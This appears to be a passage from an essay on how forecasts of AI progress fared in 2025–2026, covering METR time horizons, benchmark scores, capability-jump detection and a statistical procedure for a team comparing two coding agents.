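| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
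| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were not typical of the public. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Despite these expectations, they overestimated the year's progress on only one of the five benchmarks. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right.

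Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave, some thought the test was hard and hadn't extrapolated from existing scores. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many reasoned that companies were training their models for this kind of test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

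Epoch AI was most struck by the revenue forecast, which was about half the actual figure. Revenue is a more direct measure of usefulness than a test score, because customers decide whether the tool is worth the money. But they also pay for tools they overrate, so fast-growing revenue doesn't prove that customers gained as much as they paid.

### Old starting figures

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. It put the companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. If forecasters had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from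 underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in the year.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. In January 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she at first thought she had confused annualised revenue with the year's total. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate that seemed reasonable. Her mistake was simpler than the one people made with Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. The survey's figure was relevant, but it was four months old and the market was growing very fast.

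Some forecasters also started from an outdated SWE-bench Verified score of 55%, although OpenAI's o3 had reached about 72% by the time the organisers updated the figure. The old score probably lowered their forecasts, but the median forecast was still too high. A forecast that starts too low can still end up too high if it overestimates the growth that follows.

### What the expert panels expected

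Surveys of recognised experts show more underestimation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY.

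Experts underestimated AI progress again in late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. However, a reader pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, so perhaps two of those were problems no model had solved before. The forecast was clearly too low, but "five years of progress in a month" would be a poor description of the result.

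The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of these people stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

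The panel also forecast the longest time horizon of any model by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the medians for all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

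The median expert expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. The best models may already be close. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If that ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is about a working week, its 80% horizon would be around seven hours. This estimate is rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since GPT-5, and the ratio may have changed too.

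### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. In March she said the forecast was too low, and explained that her extrapolation depended heavily on which years she took as the trend. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours, then the leading model's.

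| Trend | Time for the horizon to double | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| "Two doublings a year" | 6 months | 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had absorbed "two doublings a year" as a rule of thumb, and she raised the resulting forecast only a little to allow for the faster recent trend. She thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone. She seems to have anchored on an old rate of progress rather than on a score, which can happen even to someone who knows the latest results.

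The estimate that changed Cotra's mind was very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, after correcting an error that had made it 14.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about where METR had put the previous model, so the estimate alone was weak evidence of progress. Cotra relied more on the model's results on the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time.

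She then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. The "working week" in accounts of METR's November update is about 40 hours, so her January median was too low. But the outcome so far is near the top of the range she gave, which should happen fairly often to a well-calibrated forecaster. Her March guess now looks too high, perhaps because she overcorrected after one surprising result, although the year isn't over and METR's new tasks differ from the old ones.

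### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, within about three years. It includes many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A reassessment later in 2026 raised that to between 70% and 90%.

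Their worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, where they expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they forecast, at around $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on the coding test and underestimated revenue.

Their grade for time horizons depends on the prediction used for comparison. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error. Many readers will have seen only the published curve.

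The authors also judged that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025, around the start of the scenario. They cite METR's 2025 trial, which had found a slowdown among experienced developers. By the end of the year, they thought, AI helped about as much as they had originally believed it did at the beginning. If the lower estimate is right, the tools improved more during 2025 than the original estimate would imply.

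A few months later, the same group revised its forecasts in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both also changed their forecasts of when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

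Cotra's forecast was too low and the *AI 2027* forecasts were too high. These results are compatible because the forecasts started from different expectations and mostly covered different years. Progress on coding tests in 2025 was slower than some enthusiasts had hoped, and in early 2026 it was faster than expected by people who had adjusted to the pace of 2025. A rule such as "AI forecasts are always too high" would have failed in one of those two years.

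### How far time horizons still work

To calculate a time horizon, METR has an agent attempt each task in its suite, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes skilled people. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%, so it doesn't depend on how long the agent takes.

The curve is only reliable where there are enough tasks that the best models sometimes fail. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number that take a person eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. By May this was no longer enough, and METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Human times are also harder to get for the longest tasks. Of the 19 long software tasks that Cotra discussed, only five had times from people who had done them, and the rest had estimates.

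In November, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, such as designing tests for AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models scored the arguments less well than people did. The doubling time of about 3.6 months applies to checkable tasks and amounts to a tenfold increase in a year.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be anything from 17 to 92. If all the horizons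 are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. But if METR tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would be wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On a chart of horizons, a model would seem to jump ahead as it crossed that easier range.

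A project that takes a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs, while a bug that takes an hour to fix is hard to share among several people. Cotra suspects that agents which can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, if other agents can divide up the work and keep good records. The horizon could then rise sharply without a matching improvement in the agents. She doubts this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

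The time horizon is even less informative about programmers' everyday work. Naam calculates that the length of task that agents handle reliably inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. A time horizon is still useful for comparing models on similar, checkable tasks.

### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is an improvement clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed. To recognise one, an evaluator needs a score that can be compared over time, the usual rate of improvement, and the time since the earlier score. A single benchmark is hard to use for this because models soon reach its maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can separate the best models when easier ones no longer do. A point on the index has no everyday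 meaning, but evaluators can compare the index's rate of change from year to year.

In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) launched on 9 November, then scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The gain can be converted into time:

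5 points ÷ 14 points a year × 12 months = about 4.3 months of progress

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so about six to ten weeks had passed. The trend predicts a gain of 1.5 to 2.7 points over that time, and the actual gain exceeded this by two to three months' progress. By this test, Fable 5.2 was a moderate jump.

It is safer to compare a new model with the whole trend than with the last record alone, because that record may have been unusually high or low. At the beginning of 2026 the best score was 154, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. Adding a year's growth of 14 points gives 168, so Fable 5.2 was about six points above the trend. But GPT-6 Astra, at 169, had already been about three points above it in September, so about half of Fable 5.2's lead over the trend had appeared by then. In January, Cotra had forecast a score of 169 for the end of 2026.

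How far a score must exceed expectations to count as a jump depends on how much scores normally vary. A record is also partly luck, since it is the best of many results. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 about a week later, so luck is unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's result.

### A jump or a faster trend

A model can also score above the old trend line because progress has sped up. After a single jump of six points, scores continue to rise by 14 points a year from a higher level. If the rate has instead doubled to 28 points a year, the lead over the old trend keeps growing.

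The first impressive model isn't enough to show whether progress jumped once or its rate doubled, because the two are hard to tell apart early on. Five months after the change, a single jump would give a total gain of 11.8 points (6 + 5.8) and a doubled rate would give 11.7. By ten months the gains would be 17.7 and 23.3, and a few new models should be enough to tell which is right.

Researchers are having this argument about Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on the company's own version of Epoch's index. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the change to AI doing AI research.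 Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores that METR could publish. METR had argued against a single jump with no change in speed. But dprkay found that the points also fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is within METR's interval, so the disagreement is about how much of the gain came at once.

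Whether Fable 5.2 counts as a jump also depends on which trend it is compared with. The faster line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year. If the two indexes have similar scales, five points at that rate is about two months of progress, roughly the time since GPT-6 Astra was released. Fable 5.2 would then be an ordinary release by the trend of the past year, even though it is a jump by the trend since 2024. Evaluators should therefore say which trend they are using.

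Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year. If most of the change was a single jump, that extrapolation assumes too fast a rate of progress. The forecast is worth recording because anyone will be able to check it by late 2027.

A few forecasts have been so far off that the exact trend hardly matters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* looks at how models perform when they must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for such answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is most likely 15 to 40 minutes, with a widest range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end of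 that range exceeds the forecast for 2028. The exact figure is doubtful because the model solved nearly all their tasks, but the jump itself is not in doubt.

### False jumps and false plateaus

Percentage scores make progress look fastest in the middle of the range. Suppose one model raises the best score on a test from 10% to 50%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 98%. The later gain looks a fifth as large, even though the later model cut failures by 80% and the earlier one cut them by less than half.

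Odds, the number of successes for each failure, give a fairer comparison. The odds rise ninefold in the first case, from 1 to 9 up to 1 to 1, and more than fivefold in the second, from 9 to 1 up to 49 to 1. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, so that equal multiples become equal distances:

- From 10% to 50%: ln(1) − ln(1/9) = 2.2
- From 90% to 98%: ln(49) − ln(9) = 1.7

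In log-odds, the later gain is about three-quarters as large as the earlier one. The median forecast for 2025 was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, but in log-odds the two errors are almost the same size, at 0.55 and 0.57. But converting scores to log-odds can't correct for faulty tests that cap a score.

Changing the test set-up can produce a false jump even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified the first score of 100%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

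Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz. Comparing that with GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% would put Astra 21 points ahead, although it was almost 9 points behind on the standard set-up. The adapted score does show what the model can do with suitable software around it, which may matter more to someone who can use that software. But it can't be compared with standard scores to measure how much models have improved. Even the standard scores have risen enormously, from less than 1% eight months earlier.

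A change in the tasks can have the same effect. When METR moved to its larger suite in January, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. Anyone comparing a new model's score on the new suite with an old model's score on the old one would have counted that half hour as progress.

Frequent releases can make steady progress look like a plateau. If models improve by 14 points a year, a company that releases one model a year improves by 14 points with each release, and one that releases monthly improves by just over one. A user who tries every monthly version may never notice an improvement, while someone who comes back after a year sees the same 14 points all at once.

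### GPT-5 in August 2025

*tdko's shortform* reported at the time that METR gave GPT-5 a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The previous record was 1 hour 50 minutes, held by xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI's o3, from April, had 1 hour 32 minutes. Some people still took GPT-5's poor reception as a sign that progress was stalling.

The table shows what the trend would have predicted for GPT-5, using two doubling times. The long-run doubling time is 212 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated a faster one of 135 days for 2025 up to then.

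| Starting from | Days before GPT-5 | Prediction at 212 days | Prediction at 135 days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 113 | 2 h 13 min | 2 h 44 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Grok 4 | 29 | 2 h 1 min | 2 h 8 min | 2 h 17 min |

GPT-5 was very close to the long-run trend and a little behind the faster trend when measured from o3, and slightly ahead of both when measured from Grok 4. Given the usual uncertainty in these horizons, none of these differences means much, so GPT-5 was neither a jump nor a plateau.

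GPT-5's name probably made the disappointment worse by leading people to compare the model with GPT-4, which had come out 29 months earlier and had seemed a huge advance. At the long-run rate, horizons grow about eighteenfold in 29 months. But people had already received most of that progress through o3 and other models in between, so GPT-5 could add only the last part. Someone who went straight from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 in August would have seen a much larger improvement.

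Some disappointment was reasonable. Greenblatt had thought it possible that horizons would reach eight hours by then, and GPT-5 was far below that. He concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. It is sensible to lower the chance of extremely fast progress after a high forecast fails, and this is a much smaller step than deciding that progress has stopped.

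Tdko also compared GPT-5 with a curve from *AI 2027*, which showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and tdko couldn't see how any model would close the gap that year. None did, and the best figure was still about 1.5 hours in April 2026. But tdko took the result as strong evidence against the forecasting model behind the curve, in which growth keeps speeding up. That conclusion went too far if this was the curve in which the authors later found the error, because horizons in 2025 kept pace with the forecasting model's central prediction.

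On 24 November 2025, less than four months after GPT-5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a METR time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The record had more than doubled since GPT-5, in about half the time it would have taken on the long-run trend. A programmer who decided in August that coding agents had stopped improving, and didn't test another one that year, would have missed one of the fastest improvements up to that time. People who disliked GPT-5 may still have been right about it, because many used it for conversation or writing, and METR measures mainly software tasks.

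## How to judge a new tool without anchoring on the first impression

A lucky first week with a coding agent can mislead its user as badly as an unlucky one, so a fair evaluation shouldn't depend on which one the user had. The procedure in the table suits a team, and one person can follow a smaller version. Studies of coding agents directly support some of the steps, while others rest on research in medicine or politics, or mainly on reasoning.

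| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down a numerical expectation and what would change it | Experiments on political forecasting |
| 2. List reasons why the expectation may be wrong | Experiments on anchoring |
| 3. Draw private tasks at random from past work | Reasoning, and the tasks missing from METR's second trial |
| 4. Run the old and new tools several times on the same tasks | Repeated runs of coding agents |
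| 5. Grade the work without knowing which tool produced it | Medical trials |
| 6. Count the time people spend | METR's trials |
| 7. Score the expectation and set a date for a retest | Reasoning, and the pace of change since 2025 |

Suppose a small team maintains a company's billing software. The team has used one coding agent for a year and is considering a newer one.

### Writing down an expectation

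Before anyone tries the new agent, each member of the team writes down how likely it is to complete at least 12 of 20 past tasks. An enthusiast who has seen a demonstration says 80%, and a sceptic who once lost a day to an early agent says 30%. The team also agrees to switch if the new agent completes at least four more tasks than the old one and takes no more of their time.

Agreeing on the rule first stops people from choosing a standard that suits the result. It also lets the team work out how often luck alone would satisfy the rule. If both agents had a 40% chance on every task, the new one would complete at least four more tasks than the old one about one time in eight.

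A sensible starting point for the forecast is how much earlier upgrades helped on the team's own work. There is some evidence that such comparisons improve forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, researchers in a tournament sponsored by the US government asked volunteers to predict political and economic events. They gave a randomly chosen group up to an hour of training, which included advice to look up how often similar events had happened before. In each of the four years, the trained group's average error, measured by the Brier score (explained below), was 6% to 12% smaller. Forecasts that people justified with such comparisons were also more accurate, though this may be because better forecasters make more comparisons. Most of the volunteers had studied at graduate level, and none of the questions were about coding agents.

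### Arguing against the first impression

Knowing about anchoring doesn't protect people from it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) note in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* that warning people about the effect, and even telling them its direction, had not reduced it in earlier studies. They tried asking people for counter-arguments instead, a method known as "consider the opposite".

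One of the experimenters took a ten-year-old car to 60 mechanics and dealers and suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks. Half of the experts then gave their own estimate. The other half first had to give arguments against the suggested price. The first group's average estimates were 2,520 marks after the low suggestion and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043. The second group's were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347, which is two-thirds smaller.

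A second experiment, with 31 students and questions about German politics, was less encouraging. Some students listed arguments for a high answer and others for a low one, regardless of which number they had seen. The arguments moved their estimates up or down, but did not significantly shrink the gap between estimates that followed a high number and those that followed a low one. Listing arguments may therefore push an estimate in one direction whether or not it needs correcting. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that the method can distort a judgment that was already accurate.

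*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Some participants had to give two reasons why a suggested number was wrong. This reduced the gap between the answers people gave after high and low suggestions from 20 days to 14 when they set a deadline for answering emails, and from 18.6 points to 9.8 when they rated an employee's performance. Individual effects ranged from small to large (0.23 to 0.76 standard deviations). The scenarios were fictional, so the effect in a real office could be smaller.

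Broader studies also find that anchoring is strong and that people can reduce it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, with smaller effects in studies that tried to counter anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that countermeasures help. But its results don't fit well with the theory behind "consider the opposite", that an anchor works by bringing supporting facts to mind, so the method may work for some other reason.

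General lessons about bias seem to help less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such teaching. The average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, and it's unclear whether the improvement carries over to real decisions.

In the billing team, the enthusiast writes down two reasons why 80% may be too high, such as the demonstration's use of a small new program. The sceptic writes down two reasons why 30% may be too low, such as the age of the agent that wasted the day. Both may then change their numbers. Two reasons are enough, because Nagtegaal and colleagues found in informal trials that people struggled to think of a third. Someone who runs out of objections may decide that the first impression was right.

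### Choosing the tasks

The team lists every task it finished in the past six months, including those the old agent failed, and picks 20 with a random-number generator. People who choose tasks by hand tend to choose with the tool in mind. For example, developers in METR's second trial withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Testing a new agent only on the tasks the old one failed would make the old one look worse than it is, because some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose the old agent has a 40% chance of completing each task and fails 12 out of 20. On a second try, it would complete about five of those 12. A new agent that was no better would also complete about five, and would seem to have solved five problems that were too hard for the old one. The old agent therefore has to repeat every task in the test, whether it passed or failed the first time.

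The tasks should also be private. If a problem and its solution are on the public internet, a model may have learned the answer in training, so its success is weak evidence that it can do new work. For the same reason, the team should check whether the provider trains on the code it receives. The team should also delete the project's later history from the test copy, because an agent could look up the original fix there.

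Similar tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. If five of the 20 depend on the same tax rule, an agent that misunderstands the rule will fail all five. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the margin of error on one reading test tripled once he accounted for the fact that many questions were about the same passage.

### Running both agents

Each agent should start every task from the code as it was before the original work, with the same instructions and the same limits on time and cost. It should also attempt each task several times, because results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models to always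 choose the most likely next word did not remove the variation. On 20 tasks the variation would be about five times as large (√(500/20) = 5), typically enough to shift an agent's score by one or two tasks.

These were open models, well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models' results also vary between runs, some less than others. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and change web applications, the grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The average grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by only 0.001, so their order in the ranking is not meaningful.

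Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and a user who can check results automatically and retry may get close to that rate. It solved only 15.5% in all five attempts, which is about the share of tasks a user can rely on it for if it must work unattended every time.

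The team should average the runs into one score per task before comparing the agents, since three attempts at the same task don't count as three separate tasks. It should also check whether a lead comes from a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks after one run, but by 0.300 on one of those tasks. If the overall score is a simple average, the other configuration did slightly better on the remaining four tasks combined.

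### Grading without knowing the tool

Automatic tests filter out the clear failures. Someone then removes the agents' names and any telltale comments from the remaining changes, and shuffles the changes. Colleagues who did not run the agents read them and decide whether they would accept them.

Medical trials provide the best evidence for hiding this information. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials in which some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew judged the treatment more favourably, with odds of reporting a bad result 0.86 times those of the assessors who did not. If the same held for coding agents, an agent that failed half its tasks would appear to fail about 46% of them.

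The bias is larger where grading involves judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no results, which would turn a 50% failure rate into 39%. It found almost no bias in studies that combined subjective and objective results. Hiding the agent's name therefore matters little for an automatic test but a lot when a colleague decides whether code is clear enough to accept.

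Labels can influence programmers too, but the evidence is mixed. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) cites an earlier study in which engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-generated. In its own experiment, conducted where AI use was normal, an AI label made no difference to the ratings, but the author's seniority did, even though the code was identical. The experiment didn't compare the names of two AI tools, but a famous model's name could plausibly have the same influence as a senior title.

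The graders should also guess which agent wrote each change. If they guess right much more than half the time, they can recognise the agents by their style, and the team should trust the grades less.

### Counting people's time

Each task goes to two programmers who didn't do the original work, and a coin toss decides who uses which agent. If one person used both agents on the same task, the second attempt would benefit from the first. Each programmer records the minutes spent on prompts, waiting, review and repair. Suppose these are the totals for the billing team.

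| Hours for 20 tasks | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting, with nothing else to do | 1 | 2 |
| Reviewing the work | 5 | 7 |
| Repairing or redoing failed work | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 16 |

The old agent passed 8 of the 20 tasks and the new one passed 14, which is 75% more. But the new agent cut the team's hours by only 11%, because it took longer and its larger changes took more time to review. A team would expect far too much of the new agent if it counted only passes, and would think it was worse than the old one if it counted only review time.

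METR found in its second trial that waiting time is hard to record. The simplest method is to run one agent at a time during the test and count waiting time only when the programmer can't do anything else useful.

### What 8 against 14 means

The new agent's success rate was 70% and the old one's was 40%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error treats the two results as separate samples:

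- Standard error: √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.7 × 0.3/20) = 0.15
- 95% interval: 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or about 1 to 59 points

The new agent is probably better, but the improvement could be tiny or huge. With 80 tasks and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the interval would be about 15 to 45 points. A person working alone with ten tasks would get an interval of −12 to 72 points and could detect only a very large difference.

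Even the interval from 1 to 59 is a little too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small tests. If an agent passed all 20 tasks, for example, the formula would put its success rate at 100% with no margin of error. One of the better methods they mention gives −1 to 54 points for the billing team's result, which just includes zero. Another, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives the new agent about a 97% chance of being better.

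The team can learn more from the same results by comparing the agents task by task. Some tasks are harder than others for any agent, and subtracting one agent's result from the other's on each task cancels out this variation. The benefit depends on how much the tasks they pass overlap. In every row of the table, the old agent passes 8 tasks and the new one passes 14.

| Only the new agent passes | Only the old agent passes | 95% interval, in points |
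|---|---|---|
| 6 tasks | 0 tasks | 9 to 51 |
| 7 tasks | 1 task | 5 to 55 |
| 8 tasks | 2 tasks | 1 to 59 |
| 10 tasks | 4 tasks | −5 to 65 |

Pairing the tasks makes the interval about 30% narrower if the new agent can do everything the old one could and six tasks more, but wider if the two agents succeed at quite different tasks. In the second case, the team might do best to keep both and use each for the work it does well.

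Paired intervals are also too narrow with so few tasks, but a simple calculation can check them. If the agents were equally good, each task that only one passed would be like a coin toss. All six tosses would favour the same agent about 3% of the time. At least seven out of eight would favour the same agent about 7% of the time, so the second row is weaker evidence than its interval suggests.

Running each task several times also helps. Miller calculates that if task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs of each task halve the variance, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds of it. For the billing team, four runs would reduce the margin from 29 points to about 21. The same number of attempts on 80 different tasks would reduce it to 15, so new tasks help more than repeats if the team has enough of them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing and averaging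 together can reveal differences several times smaller than a plain comparison can.

Very small differences are rarely worth the effort to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs to detect, and a one-point gain takes about 36.

The team should decide on the number of tasks and runs in advance. If it keeps adding tasks until the new agent is ahead, it will often find an improvement that isn't there. Comparing many tools can also produce false improvements. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models, which implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After he corrected for that number, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. His software calculates paired differences and intervals from a table of results, so a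 team doesn't need its own statistician.

### Scoring the expectation and setting a date

The new agent passed six more tasks than the old one and needed fewer hours, so by its own rule the team switches. It then scores its forecasts. The Brier score, as *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) defines it, is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the other as 0. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. The new agent did complete at least 12 tasks, so the two forecasters score:

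- Enthusiast, who said 80%: (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08
- Sceptic, who said 30%: (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.98

Someone who says 50% always scores 0.50. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating what you believe makes your score worse on average. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect to score 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.50 by saying 90%.

One forecast is a poor test of anyone's judgment. If the new agent had completed 11 tasks instead of 14, the enthusiast would have scored 1.28 and the sceptic 0.18. The team can learn more by forecasting each task separately. Someone who expected the new agent to do no better than the old one, and gave every task a 40% chance, would average 0.60, which is worse than saying 50% each time. Someone who gave every task a 60% chance would average 0.44. But the 20 forecasts aren't independent, because one wrong idea about the agent affects them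 all. Someone whose forecasts are too low in several tests in a row has probably stayed too close to an old impression.

On the day it decides, the team also sets a date for the next test, such as three months later, whether the new agent won or lost. Coding agents have improved so quickly since 2025 that a verdict from last spring is already old.

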